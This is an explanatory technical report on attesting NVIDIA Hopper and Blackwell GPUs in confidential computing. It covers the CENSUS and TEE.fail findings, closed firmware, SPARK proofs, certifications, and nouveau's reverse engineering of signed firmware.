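A third-party service might not verify the GPU evidence independently of NVIDIA. When a customer asks Intel's Trust Authority to check a CPU and GPU together, it verifies the CPU evidence itself but forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's attestation service, NRAS.

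A Blackwell customer should test its chosen verification route before depending on it. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* page, the architecture check accepts only Ampere or Hopper GPUs, but the RIM guide uses a Blackwell chip as its example. One of the two pages is probably out of date.

### What CENSUS found on Google Cloud

CENSUS, a security company in Athens, tested whether a customer could attest a CPU and a GPU together on rented hardware. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) describes a CVM on an early-access Google Cloud machine with an Intel TDX processor and an H100. Intel's combined service didn't work there because of compatibility problems, so CENSUS joined the two procedures by hand:

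1. A client outside the CVM sends a nonce to a server program inside it.
2. The server creates a key pair and a certificate. It requests a TDX quote, the CPU's signed attestation evidence, that includes the nonce and a hash of the certificate.
3. The client checks the quote and compares the CVM's measurements with known values.
4. The client opens an encrypted connection and confirms that the server uses the same certificate.
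5. The server generates a second nonce, checks that the GPU is ready and not in devtools mode, then attests the GPU and returns a token.
6. The client checks the token and uploads its workload over the same connection.

The certificate's hash ties the connection to the CVM in the quote, because an impostor would not have the matching private key. The link to the GPU is weaker because the server chooses the second nonce, so the client has to trust the server's code to request a fresh report from the right GPU. The CVM's measurements therefore need to cover that code.

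CENSUS found that the basic attestation procedures worked as expected. Its most important finding about the GPU was that the attestation report's "driver" measurements cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, but not the kernel driver itself, which runs on the CPU.

In the forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer reports compiling and loading a modified kernel driver for another purpose and finding that the GPU still passed the RIM check. A malicious driver that passed the same way could interfere with the SPDM session or expose its keys.

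CPU attestation has to cover the CVM's software because the GPU report does not. CENSUS suggests using Linux features such as dm-verity, which checks a disk's contents against known hashes, and the Integrity Measurement Architecture, which measures files. A company that checks only the GPU report could send its weights through a malicious driver to a genuine H100.

CENSUS also found that the attestation report does not record whether the GPU is ready, so the client has to rely on the server for that too. Driver version 565, which is newer than the 550 in the deployment guide, crashed the CVM's operating system. A customer should test an update before installing it everywhere, even when it fixes a security flaw.

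The CPU evidence also has limits. Google does not publish the source code of the firmware that starts the CVM, and CENSUS found no way for outsiders to rebuild Intel's TDX module and compare its hash. CENSUS also argues that Intel could re-sign an altered quote, though it considers this unlikely. CENSUS found a bug in Intel's attestation service and advises customers to compare the service's token with the original quote.

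The evaluation covered only one cloud provider's preview in early 2025, and only Intel's CPU technology. CENSUS could not turn on Multi-Instance GPU, which divides one GPU between several users, and did not establish why. It tested whether attestation worked, and its report describes no attempt to forge a GPU attestation report. The results show that a customer can combine the two kinds of evidence, but they are little evidence of how well the GPU's signing firmware would resist an attack.

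### Proving that the GPU serves this CVM

A valid GPU report does not identify the CVM that uses the GPU. Suppose a dishonest provider runs the company's job on an unprotected machine and has access to a genuine H100 elsewhere. When the company sends a nonce, the provider forwards it to that H100 and returns the signed report. The nonce is fresh, the certificates are valid and the measurements match, but the company's weights go to the unprotected machine.

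A genuine CVM with an unmodified driver prevents this. The driver requests the report from the GPU it shares session keys with, so the report describes the GPU that will receive the weights. The company can rely on this only if the CPU's evidence proves that the CVM is genuine and also covers the CVM's driver and verifier.

In October 2025, researchers showed that an attacker can forge the CPU's evidence. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes the attack, in which the attacker observes the traffic between a server's CPU and its memory using equipment that costs less than $1,000. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system. The researchers extracted an Intel key from a fully updated machine and could then forge TDX evidence for software running without any protection.

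The researchers combined the forged evidence with a GPU report from a different computer. Two applications, a host for programming notebooks and a front end for a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while running entirely unprotected. Both used dstack, a toolkit for running software in TDX. According to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (Goodin, 2025), the researchers did not need to own a GPU because they could borrow a report from someone else's.

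The attack worked because NVIDIA's report was not tied to a particular CVM and the CPU evidence that should have supplied the link was false. It did not extract an NVIDIA key or read an H100's protected memory. Adding the CVM's identity to the GPU report would make borrowing a report harder, but it wouldn't have protected the weights, because they go first to the supposed CVM, which the attacker controlled.

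In a statement that Goodin quotes, NVIDIA said that physical controls, together with protections such as Intel TDX, reduce the risk to GPUs from this kind of attack. It promised more details once the researchers published their work. Since the attack defeated TDX, the customer has to rely mainly on the other protection NVIDIA named, the provider's physical security.

The CPU makers consider the attack outside their threat models. Intel (2025) said the work did not change its position on physical attacks, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation. Goodin writes that NVIDIA excludes physical attacks too, but NVIDIA's white paper includes basic ones, such as interposers, in its threat model. Even so, an interposer on the CPU's memory can defeat the CVM on which GPU-CC depends.

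Customers can reduce the risk by finding out where the hardware is. Ordinary attestation doesn't reveal whether a server is in a guarded data centre or in what TEE.fail researcher Daniel Genkin, speaking to Goodin, called "an attacker's basement". *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes adding evidence that a CVM runs in a particular data centre. Chuang and colleagues also suggest accepting only specific CPUs that the customer knows are in secure locations.

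The company could keep a similar list of GPUs, since each has a unique identity certificate. That would stop the provider from borrowing a report from an unlisted GPU, although it could still borrow one from another GPU on the list.

Other designs combine the CPU and GPU evidence. In the Azure system that Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud describe, software in the CVM can add the GPU's measurements to a virtual Trusted Platform Module, whose evidence traces back to the CPU. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) defines a common format for reporting a TDX CVM and an NVIDIA GPU together in Azure. These designs spare customers the manual work that CENSUS had to do, but a combined result is still no more reliable than the CPU evidence in it.

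### What a pass proves

If the CPU evidence is sound, a pass shows that a genuine NVIDIA GPU with unrevoked certificates signed the report. It also shows that the GPU's firmware and measured settings matched NVIDIA's expected values when the GPU produced the report.

Passing verification can't show that the firmware is free of flaws. NVIDIA calculates the expected hashes from the firmware it releases, so a version with an undiscovered bug still passes. A version with a known bug can also pass until NVIDIA revokes its RIM certificate or the customer refuses it. A company should therefore set its own minimum driver and VBIOS versions and raise them as NVIDIA fixes security flaws.

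An attacker may also exploit a bug after the GPU has measured its firmware, which could change what the processor does without changing the hash of the original code. Requesting new reports during a long job might reveal a change in a dynamic measurement, but an attacker who controls the firmware that signs reports could make the GPU sign a false one.

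## Sorting readable code from closed code, and weighing NVIDIA's assurances

A passing attestation report identifies a GPU's firmware by its hashes. To judge whether that firmware is safe, a customer has to read the code or rely on someone who has. Outsiders can read NVIDIA's kernel drivers and its local verifier, which run on the CPU, but almost none of the code on the GPU's security processors. For that code, customers depend on NVIDIA's account of how it develops and tests firmware, and on a few outside reviews.

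### What outsiders can read

This inventory covers a Hopper or Blackwell system in GPU-CC mode.

| Item | Source code | What outsiders can get |
|---|---|---|
| Boot ROMs | Closed | Nothing |
| FSP firmware | Closed | A binary in the board's flash memory, if the owner can copy it |
| GSP-FMC | Closed | A binary in the driver package |
| GSP-RM | Closed | A binary in the driver package |
| SEC2 microcode | Closed | Probably a binary in the driver package |
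| VBIOS | Closed | A binary image in flash memory |
| Kernel-mode and UVM drivers | Open | Full source |
| CUDA user-mode driver | Closed | A binary |
| Local attestation verifier | Open | Full source |
| NVIDIA's remote attestation service | Closed | Signed results |
| Register documentation | Closed | A few register fields that appear in open code |
| Patents | Public | Broad descriptions of possible designs |

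A reviewer can learn much less from a binary if NVIDIA has encrypted it. In a blog post for the H100's early-access release, NVIDIA lists encrypted firmware among the improvements over the Turing and Ampere generations. The post doesn't say which images NVIDIA encrypts, so a reviewer has to check each file.

One quick check is to measure how random the bytes look. If *p_i* is the share of bytes with value *i*, the entropy in bits per byte is:

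*E* = −Σ *p_i* log₂ *p_i*

The maximum score is 8, and encrypted data comes very close to it. Machine code usually scores noticeably lower because some byte values occur much more often than others. Compressed files also score close to 8, so the reviewer should try to decompress a file before concluding that it is encrypted.

A file can also combine a readable header with an encrypted body. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the GSP-FMC file uses ELF, a standard format for programs, so the driver can read the signature in it. The code in the file could still be encrypted, so the reviewer should measure each part separately.

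The open kernel drivers show less about the GPU than they would have on older generations, because NVIDIA has moved much of the control work to the GSP. A reader can see which requests the driver sends to GSP-RM but not what GSP-RM does with them. Open-source developers have worked out some of the missing details for themselves.

### Which parts customers can rebuild

Anyone can compile NVIDIA's open kernel modules, as Gu and colleagues did after adding their logging code. A customer can therefore review the driver, build it and load it in the CVM. The CPU's attestation then has to cover the customer's build.

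Nobody outside NVIDIA can do this for the firmware without the source. Publishing the source would help even though outsiders couldn't sign their own builds. If NVIDIA also published its compiler versions and settings, a reviewer could compile the code and compare the result with the unsigned, unencrypted part of NVIDIA's release. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning it produces exactly the same file each time. A match would show that the GPU runs the code the reviewer read.

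### What a hash of closed code is worth

If two GPUs measure the same firmware component and get the same hash, they have loaded the same code, but the hash doesn't show what that code does.

The hash can still protect a customer from a targeted attack. If a rogue NVIDIA employee signed a malicious version of GSP-RM for one target, the GPU would accept the signature, but the measurement would not match the RIM unless someone had also added the new hash there.

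Because a RIM can list several allowed values for one record, two customers could both pass attestation with different firmware. They have to compare their measurements to confirm that they run the same code. A customer can also save its RIM files and check whether another customer received identical files for the same versions.

Hashes also help after someone finds a bug, because a researcher can publish the hash of the faulty file and other customers can check whether they have it. But comparing hashes would not reveal a backdoor that NVIDIA shipped to everyone, since all the customers' hashes would match.

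### How SPARK proofs work

NVIDIA's strongest argument for its closed firmware is that it has proved parts of the code free of certain errors. It uses SPARK, a restricted version of the Ada programming language with tools that check proofs about programs. The fullest published account is AdaCore's *Adoption of SPARK Ushers in a New Era in Security-Critical Software Development*. AdaCore sells SPARK tools, so this is marketing material, but most of its claims come from named NVIDIA engineers and managers.

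NVIDIA had mainly used C and C++ for this kind of firmware. SPARK can prevent a common mistake that C allows. Suppose a program has a 4,096-byte buffer, and the host requests a write of *n* bytes starting at position *o*. The programmer checks that *o* + *n* ≤ 4,096. With 32-bit unsigned numbers, however, a sum that exceeds 4,294,967,295 wraps around and starts again from zero.

If the host chooses *o* = 4,294,967,290 and *n* = 16, the true sum is 4,294,967,306, but the program calculates 10. The check passes and the program writes far outside the buffer. GSP-FMC handles addresses and sizes from the host when it starts, so it needs to avoid this kind of mistake.

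SPARK's prover would reject the write, because it must show that every position falls inside the buffer for every possible input. The programmer can fix the code by checking first that *n* ≤ 4,096 and then that *o* ≤ 4,096 − *n*, since neither check can wrap around.

SPARK programmers write such requirements into the code as contracts. A precondition must be true before a procedure runs, and a postcondition must be true when it finishes. The prover checks that each caller meets the precondition and that, when it is met, the postcondition will hold.

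The simpler kind of proof shows that a program has no run-time errors, such as overflows or out-of-range memory accesses. James Xu, who manages GPU software security at NVIDIA, told AdaCore that about 70% of common published vulnerabilities can't occur in SPARK. But a signature checker could be free of run-time errors and still accept every file.

Ruling out that failure takes a functional proof, which shows that the code meets its specification. A signature checker's specification might require it to accept a file only if the signature is valid under the trusted key. The proof doesn't catch requirements missing from the specification, so if the specification omits a check for revoked firmware, code without that check can still pass.

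### Which components NVIDIA has proved

In late 2018, NVIDIA tried SPARK on two programs, a root of trust for code on several other security processors and one that resized protected memory regions. A small team converted nearly all the code from C to SPARK in three months. NVIDIA started using SPARK in selected firmware in 2019, and the number of trained developers rose from five at the end of 2018 to more than 50 by the second quarter of 2022.

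Both trial programs did jobs that GPU-CC also needs. AdaCore doesn't say which chips they were for, though, and the trial took place years before Hopper. Its later examples are closer to Hopper in date but no more specific about the hardware:

| Component | What AdaCore reports | What a customer still needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication of the GPU firmware image | NVIDIA uses SPARK | Which properties it proved |
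| Boot ROMs | Portions are in SPARK | Which portions, and on which processors |
| Secure monitor | NVIDIA uses SPARK | Which processors run it |
| Isolation kernel | NVIDIA formally verified some components | Which isolation rules the proofs cover |
| GSP-FMC, GSP-RM and SEC2 microcode | Not named | Whether any part has a proof |

AdaCore summarizes the results more broadly, saying that NVIDIA demonstrates the absence of run-time errors in its most critical components and proves that its root-of-trust applications meet their specifications. Those components and applications may well include the FSP's firmware, but AdaCore doesn't name the FSP.

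The omission of GSP-RM matters most because GSP-RM has the widest access to the GPU. It is also unlikely to have a full proof, since NVIDIA tends to choose smaller bodies of code for SPARK, according to AdaCore. Xu expected development in SPARK to take twice as long as in C, but he found the delay minor as long as NVIDIA kept to small, well-isolated areas. A customer should assume that GSP-RM has no proof unless NVIDIA can show one.

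Speed is less of an obstacle. Cameron Buschardt, the engineer responsible for the architecture of an embedded operating system at NVIDIA, compared new SPARK modules with equivalent C modules. The compiled code was almost identical, and he saw no difference in performance.

Second-hand accounts make stronger claims. *Resilience and Secure by Design Are Replacing Patch and Pray* (2025), a Security Point Break blog report on NVIDIA's Black Hat talk, describes the boot ROM and separation kernel as written in SPARK, without limiting this to parts of them. AdaCore's narrower wording is more credible because AdaCore sells SPARK and would have a strong incentive to say the whole boot ROM was written in it if that were true.

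In AdaCore's *Proving Safety at Scale* (2025), Marko Mitic, who manages NVIDIA's core RISC-V team, also describes a mixture of languages, in which SPARK code can call Ada, C or assembly. The prover can show that the SPARK code meets the call's precondition, but developers have to test whether the called code meets the postcondition. A bug in a C routine could therefore break a guarantee that the proved code depends on.

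*When the RISC-V ISA is the Weakest Link* (Moy, 2021) lists memory exhaustion, missed deadlines in real-time software and the effects of cosmic rays as problems that SPARK's prover doesn't check for. Moy leads AdaCore's static analysis unit, so this list comes from the company that sells SPARK.

The proofs also apply to source code, while attestation measures the compiled firmware. Outsiders can't rebuild the firmware, so they have to trust NVIDIA that the binary on their GPU was compiled from the proved source. A large customer could ask NVIDIA for the prover's report on that release, including any checks the prover failed to prove and developers justified by hand.

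### What the separation kernel has to protect

NVIDIA's separation kernel keeps the GSP's partitions apart, including the ones for SPDM messages and attestation that the NVIDIA engineer described in the forum thread. According to RISC-V International, each virtual machine that shares a GPU also has its own partition on the GSP.

The FSP may use partitions too, since the Linux kernel documentation mentions its "Management Partition".

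This design lets NVIDIA verify partitions separately. For example, a program with the strictest automotive safety certification can run beside one with none. Security Point Break adds that each partition has a signed configuration and boundaries that the hardware enforces.

For a GPU-CC customer, the kernel's most important job is probably to protect the attestation key from GSP-RM. If the kernel fails, an attacker who has taken over GSP-RM may be able to sign false reports.

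A basic isolation rule can be written in one line. Let *M_i* be the memory that partition *i* can access, and *S_ij* the memory that partitions *i* and *j* share on purpose. For every pair of partitions:

*M_i* ∩ *M_j* = *S_ij*

No partition may change its own *M_i*, either directly or through a request to a DMA engine. The kernel must also restrict access to control registers and keys. Even then, timing may leak information between partitions that take turns on one core.

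Buschardt needed to prove that the critical portions of his code matched a model of how they should behave. He told AdaCore that his team had proved all of the model's properties, but AdaCore doesn't list them. AdaCore refers to an isolation kernel for an embedded operating system, which is almost certainly the separation kernel. An evaluator should ask NVIDIA whether the model contains the isolation rule, whether it covers DMA and whether the GPU's current firmware uses the verified version.

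### Hardware protections, built and planned

NVIDIA also added protections to its RISC-V hardware. The abstract for a 2025 DEF CON talk by Mitic and Adam Zabrocki lists pointer masking and IOPMP as existing parts of the design. Zabrocki is NVIDIA's director of offensive security.

Pointer masking makes a processor ignore the top bits of a memory address, so software can store a small tag there. This doesn't stop an attack by itself, but it supports memory tagging, which gives each block of memory a tag and rejects an access if the pointer's tag doesn't match. If the tags have *k* bits and the system chooses them at random, a stray pointer has a 1 in 2^*k* chance of matching, or 1 in 16 with four-bit tags.

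Security Point Break describes pointer masking as scrambling addresses, which is a different technique. That mistake is another reason to prefer NVIDIA's own descriptions.

IOPMP limits which parts of memory a DMA engine or other device can reach. The separation kernel needs such a control because a core's own memory protection doesn't check DMA transfers. Without it, a compromised partition could use the DMA engine to copy another partition's data.

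Control-flow integrity makes it harder for an attacker to redirect a program after corrupting its memory. In one common form, the processor keeps a protected second copy of each return address and stops the program if the two copies differ.

The accounts conflict on whether NVIDIA's chips already have this protection. Security Point Break lists control-flow integrity and memory tagging as features that NVIDIA has introduced. The DEF CON abstract describes both as ways NVIDIA is preparing for future threats, and according to his biography there, Zabrocki is still working on memory tagging. The abstract is closer to the source, so an evaluator shouldn't count either feature in favour of Hopper or Blackwell without confirmation from NVIDIA.

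NVIDIA's H100 post also lists fault-injection countermeasures among the additions in Turing and Ampere. In a fault-injection attack, an attacker briefly disturbs a chip, for example through its power supply, so that it skips an instruction or gets a wrong result. Skipping a signature check could let unsigned code run even if the software has no bugs. The post doesn't describe the countermeasures, so outsiders can't easily judge how strong they are.

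### What NVIDIA's own attackers found

NVIDIA's internal offensive security team looks for weaknesses in the company's designs. At DEF CON in 2021, researchers Zabrocki and Matrosov presented one of the team's exercises, their attack on NVIDIA firmware written in SPARK. RISC-V International describes the work as a detailed analysis of the RISC-V design by NVIDIA's Product Security group.

According to Moy, the researchers used an extension of Ghidra, a reverse-engineering tool, to make the compiled firmware readable. This led them to a vulnerability in the RISC-V specification itself, which they exploited on an NVIDIA chip through glitching, a form of fault injection.

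Moy argues that SPARK forced the attackers to look beyond the software. The result supports NVIDIA's claim that the proofs remove many easy targets, and NVIDIA deserves credit for letting its staff present a successful attack on its own chip. But the proofs didn't prevent the attack, because they hold only if the processor running the software behaves as expected.

One exercise also can't rule out exploitable bugs in other SPARK firmware, let alone in firmware written in C. NVIDIA's researchers could get help from colleagues who had the source code and hardware designs. An outside team would have to start with whatever binary it could obtain, so it might be unable to repeat the test.

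### One assurance that outsiders could test

NVIDIA says in its H100 post that GPU-CC encrypts command buffers, synchronization primitives, exception metadata and other internal driver data to prevent side-channel attacks. This description is too broad, because Gu and colleagues found plaintext queue details and SEC2 completion signals.

NVIDIA's general statement was accurate for some data paths and wrong for others, and the researchers could discover this only because the driver's source was open. Outsiders would find it much harder to detect a similar mismatch between a description and the code inside the FSP or SEC2.

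### What the H100's FIPS certificate covers

The H100 has passed one formal outside assessment, under FIPS 140-3, a standard the US and Canadian governments use for cryptographic products. Corsec, the consultancy that worked with NVIDIA on the validation, reports in *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* that the H100 achieved Level 2, with certificate number 5446.

The *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* from sec-certs, a project that tracks security certificates, lists the H100 as under test from 22 February 2024. atsec's *Cryptographic Testing* dates certificate 5445 to 28 July 2026 and certificate 5461 to 5 August. If certificates are numbered in order of issue, the H100 received its certificate between those dates, almost two and a half years after it was listed.

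A FIPS laboratory checks that a product implements its approved algorithms correctly, tests itself and manages its keys properly. Level 2 adds further requirements, such as that physical tampering must leave evidence. A pass is useful evidence about the H100's cryptography, but weaker evidence about the rest of the firmware, such as whether GSP-RM handles a malformed command safely.

Each certificate covers a defined module and particular versions. NIST publishes a security policy that sets out these limits. A customer should read it before relying on the certificate, mainly to check whether the module includes the FSP, the GSP and SEC2, and whether the tested firmware is the version on their GPU.

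Blackwell customers need to look for a separate certificate. NIST's *IUT List* (2026), which covers products that laboratories are still testing, displayed 225 entries on 28 November, none of them from NVIDIA. A Blackwell GPU could already be past that stage, because NIST moves a product to another list when the laboratory submits its report.

NVIDIA had at least one product on that other list. According to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* (2026), NIST was reviewing the Platform Security Controller (PSC) of Vera, NVIDIA's data-centre CPU, in early November. An NVIDIA glossary defines the PSC as an embedded security engine. The PSC's validation would not cover the processors in a Blackwell GPU.

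### Deeper reviews and what they publish

NVIDIA has had one of its other products evaluated more thoroughly. sec-certs' *NVIDIA DRIVE OS Virtualization Software v6.0.9.3.1* (2026) records a February 2026 report under Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products. SGS Brightsight, the laboratory, assessed the software at level EAL4, where evaluators have access to source code and must look for vulnerabilities.

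That software runs on vehicle computers, so the certificate isn't evidence about the H100's firmware. It does show that NVIDIA can let an outside laboratory examine closed code without publishing it. A customer could reasonably ask NVIDIA to have the FSP's firmware and the separation kernel examined the same way.

The Open Compute Project, an industry group that develops shared designs for data-centre hardware, has a firmware review programme called SAFE. Fox-IT, a security company, explains that each review starts with a threat model and follows a common method. The reviews have no pass or fail result, so a SAFE report doesn't mean the reviewers approved the product.

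IOActive, which carries out OCP S.A.F.E. reviews, says in *OCP S.A.F.E. Cybersecurity Services* (2026) that the manufacturer receives a confidential full report and a signed short version for publication. The company links to a public short report on a threat model for a product from the memory maker SK hynix.

For sensitive parts such as a root of trust or a security processor, IOActive recommends reviewing more than the firmware. Ideally, reviewers would also examine the register-transfer-level code, which describes the chip's logic, and test the physical chip for side channels and resistance to fault injection. Such a review would help answer questions about the FSP's boot ROM that reviewers cannot settle from a hash or a FIPS certificate.

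A customer should search SAFE's public reports for one that covers its exact GPU and firmware version. If there is one, the customer should check the report's scope before its findings, because a review of the threat model alone involves much less than a review of the code. The customer can then ask NVIDIA for the full report under a confidentiality agreement.

A customer can also ask NVIDIA whether a given GPU contains Caliptra, a root of trust for chips whose hardware design and firmware are open source. Using Caliptra could reduce the amount of closed code at the start of the boot sequence, but the customer would still need evidence that the manufactured chip matched the published design.

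Some outsiders have looked at NVIDIA's closed code in private. Buschardt told AdaCore that customers review the company's security closely, and Xu described discussions with an external auditor who examines the code. AdaCore doesn't identify these reviewers, the products they examined or what they found. A company that rents GPUs from a cloud provider can ask whether the provider has done such a review and how much of the result it can share.

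Xu also said NVIDIA can tell an auditor not to search SPARK code line by line for misused pointers and overflows. That is fair advice for code that has been fully proved free of run-time errors. The auditor can then spend the time on the specifications, the C and assembly that the proved code calls, and firmware that has no proof.

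## Studying closed firmware from outside, as open-source driver developers do

The developers of nouveau, the community's Linux driver for NVIDIA GPUs, had to start without NVIDIA's source code, which a private auditor may get to read. They learned how the hardware works by watching NVIDIA's driver operate it. An evaluator can use the same methods on Hopper and Blackwell, but these methods now reveal less about the chip because NVIDIA first reserved some functions for signed firmware and then moved much of the driver's work into the GSP.

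### Recording and replaying register writes

A driver controls a GPU largely by reading and writing its control registers, which the CPU sees as memory addresses. The Linux kernel includes a tool called mmiotrace that records each access. According to nouveau's *Memory Mapped I/O Trace*, a volunteer makes a recording in four steps:

1. Start the trace.
2. Load NVIDIA's driver and start the graphical desktop.
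3. Run a simple 3D program for a few seconds.
4. Stop the trace and send it to the developers, with the driver version and a list of the connected monitors.

Each entry has a timestamp, and the volunteer can insert markers during the recording. If they add a marker just before changing the screen resolution, the accesses that follow probably include those that set the new resolution.

The raw trace is a long list of addresses and values. An envytools program called demmio looks up each address in a database of known registers and adds a note, so each newly identified register makes later traces easier to read.

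A developer can find out which writes matter by replaying them. Nouveau's list of *Tools that help the driver writing process* includes nvapeek and nvapoke, which let a developer read and write registers by hand. The developer repeats the recorded writes in order, checks that the hardware reaches the same state, and then leaves some out. If only one of 1,024 writes mattered, leaving out half of the remaining candidates each time would find it in ten attempts. Several writes may depend on one another, in which case the search takes longer.

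The replay also has to wait wherever the driver waits. For example, if the driver reads a status register until one bit changes, the replay has to wait for that bit before sending the next value.

Other tools record what programs send to the driver. An early one, REnouveau, ran small graphics tests and recorded how the command queue and registers changed. Its developers did not disassemble NVIDIA's driver. Mesa's *External Hardware Documentation and Resources*, from the project that writes Linux's open-source graphics libraries, recommends a newer tool called envyhooks for capturing the proprietary driver's commands.

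### Working out Falcon's instruction set

A register trace can also capture firmware. If the driver uploads a Falcon program one word at a time through control registers, the trace contains the whole program. If the driver uses DMA instead, the trace contains only the program's address, so the developer has to copy the program from memory.

Reading that program requires knowing Falcon's instruction set. On a Falcon that accepts unsigned code, a researcher can test an unknown instruction by running it. For example, the researcher can put 5 in one register and 3 in another, run the instruction and save the result where the host can read it. The result suggests the operation: 8 for addition, 2 for subtraction, 7 for bitwise OR, 6 for exclusive OR and 1 for bitwise AND. More inputs can confirm the guess. Changing one bit of the instruction at a time then shows which bits select the registers.

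Once the researcher knows enough instructions, a disassembler can use that knowledge to decode whole programs. The envytools disassembler, envydis, has a companion program, envyas, that turns readable instructions back into machine code. The *envydis and envyas documentation* gives four stars to the tools' support for Falcon and two to their support for the instruction set that runs graphics and CUDA programs on Fermi, a GPU generation from 2010.

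The hardware manual has more gaps. *falcon microprocessor* (Kościelnicka, 2013) lists chapters on topics from arithmetic to the cryptographic unit, but the *Memory interface* chapter, which should explain how a Falcon reaches external memory, consists of headings and "write me" notes. envytools also lists the changes in Falcon version 4.1 as unknown. So if the public manual doesn't describe a feature, an evaluator can't assume the feature is absent.

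With an assembler, the nouveau developers could write their own firmware. A comment on the forum of Phoronix, a Linux hardware news site, describes two programs that a graphics driver needs. One saves the graphics engine's state when the GPU switches between applications. The other runs on the power management unit (PMU), which controls the fan and helps change clock speeds. The nouveau developers wrote complete replacements for the first program on GPUs up to the first Maxwell generation, and they also wrote PMU firmware.

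Replacement firmware is stronger evidence of understanding than an annotated trace. If the developers had misunderstood an important instruction or register, the engine would probably have failed.

### What signed firmware took away

On 26 September 2014, NVIDIA engineer Ritger told the nouveau mailing list that some functions of Maxwell GPUs would be available only to Falcon firmware that NVIDIA had signed (*NVIDIA Falcon Microprocessor Security*, 2014). He called the restricted set "pretty small" but expected it to grow in later generations, and he suspected the decision would be unpopular.

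The nouveau developers could still use reverse engineering to work out what a program had to do and write their own version, but they couldn't produce NVIDIA's signature. They had to wait for NVIDIA to supply signed files.

The restriction started with the second Maxwell generation, sold as the GeForce GTX 900 series. NVIDIA published the first signed files for it on 15 February 2016, almost 17 months after Ritger's message. Phoronix's *That Was Fast* puts the developers' wait at "the better part of two years". Courbot (2016), in *GM200/GM204 signed firmware for Nouveau*, apologised for the delay on NVIDIA's behalf and explained how the files worked:

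1. The hardware checks a signed loader called ACR (Access Controlled Regions), which runs on the PMU.
2. ACR creates a write-protected region in GPU memory.
3. The other signed firmware goes into this region, where the GPU can verify and load it without anyone tampering with it.

Ampere's boot sequence uses a write-protected region in much the same way. Courbot's message made the idea public years before Hopper because the nouveau developers needed to understand the loading process without access to the loader's source.

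Nouveau developer Ben Skeggs had a 3D game running on one of the new GPUs in less than 24 hours, according to Phoronix's *Nouveau Developers Already Got 3D Games Running On Maxwell GPUs*. This suggests that the missing signatures had held the developers back more than any lack of knowledge.

The files restored only part of what nouveau had lost. NVIDIA had built a special ACR for nouveau that would load firmware only for the graphics engine. The developers still couldn't use the PMU to control the fan or raise the clock speed.

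The same thing happened with Pascal, the next generation. *Nouveau* (Herbst and Peres, 2017), a status update by two of the driver's developers, reports that NVIDIA released most of the graphics firmware a year after launch, but the power management firmware was still missing. Phoronix's *Nouveau's GTX 1000 Acceleration Support Queued In DRM-Next* judged that Kepler, released in 2012, still had the best nouveau support. On Kepler, the driver passed 6,422 of 6,516 tests (98.6%) in a standard graphics suite.

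A GPU normally starts at a low clock speed and relies on its driver to raise that speed for demanding work. If the memory stays at half its full clock speed, a program that spends most of its time moving data will run at roughly half speed. InsiderLLM's *nvdriver Unlocks What NVIDIA Kept From You?* reports a recent test in which raising a Tesla V100's memory clock by 26.2%, from 877.5 to 1,107 MHz, increased its measured bandwidth by 26.8%, from 821.85 to 1,041.72 GB/s.

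The test used an unofficial driver that ran the memory above its rated speed. The V100 has no GPU-CC, but the result suggests that an H100 owner should check whether the host can still change the chip's clocks or voltages in GPU-CC mode, since unstable settings can make the chip miscalculate.

### How the GSP helped nouveau

In 2022, NVIDIA published the source code of its kernel drivers with driver release 515. According to *nouveau*, a set of slides by Dave Airlie, who maintains the Linux kernel's graphics code, the same release included firmware for the GSP. Airlie notes that it worked only on Turing and later GPUs, and at first only on data-centre models.

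The GSP firmware solved nouveau's clock problem. The driver could send the GSP a request to change the clock speed, so it no longer needed its own PMU firmware or detailed knowledge of the clock registers. NVIDIA also let Linux distributors ship the firmware. *A Nouveau graphics driver update* (Corbet, 2023) reports on a talk in which Airlie said nouveau could now run NVIDIA GPUs at full speed, like the proprietary driver.

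Initial GSP support entered Linux 6.7 in late 2023, more than nine years after Ritger's announcement. It did not help owners of second-generation Maxwell, Pascal or Volta GPUs, because the firmware runs only on Turing and later GPUs.

Nouveau had been slow because of its own software as well as the firmware. Airlie also described a new compiler for graphics programs that raised one result from 20 frames per second to more than 1,000. Published comparisons between nouveau and NVIDIA's driver therefore can't show how much the signature requirement slowed nouveau unless they separate its effect from that of the software.

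Airlie said that many of the firmware's calls are undocumented and that the interface can change between versions. Ritger warned about the same problem in 2014, when NVIDIA's engineers already assumed that Falcon firmware and the driver would change together. An evaluator who works out a message format should record the driver version and check the format again after an update.

### How the GSP enlarged the closed part

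Nouveau's developers had to find out which registers to set on older GPUs and in what order, so its source code is a public record of how those GPUs work. On GSP-based GPUs, most of this detail is inside NVIDIA's firmware. Rust for Linux's *Nova GPU Driver* gives that as a reason to write a new driver, since much of nouveau's reverse-engineered code would be unnecessary.

The new driver, Nova, supports only GPUs with a GSP and is meant to replace nouveau on them. One part, Nova-Core, starts the GSP and exchanges messages with it, and the other, Nova-DRM, provides the graphics functions that applications use. NVIDIA engineers, including Courbot, write much of the code, which is in Rust, a language that prevents many of the memory errors common in C.

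A researcher who wants to know how the driver changes a clock speed on Kepler can trace the register writes with mmiotrace and compare them with nouveau's source. On Hopper, the same trace captures only the request to the GSP and the reply.

The closed files are also large. Airlie put them at 20–30 MB each and said that a device needs two. If half of a 24 MB file is four-byte instructions, it contains 3 million of them, and a person who understood 1,000 a day would need more than eight years to read them all. The real proportion of code may be quite different, but the estimate shows why volunteers have not produced a documented disassembly to use in place of GSP-RM's source.

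### Nova on Hopper and Blackwell

Nova now contains code to start Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, but the public test results cover few of the models that matter for GPU-CC. As of February 2026, Hubbard had tested his patches on one Ampere and one Blackwell card from NVIDIA's RTX range. He thought Hopper might work but had not tried it, and he said he hadn't "even thought about Blackwell data center GPUs."

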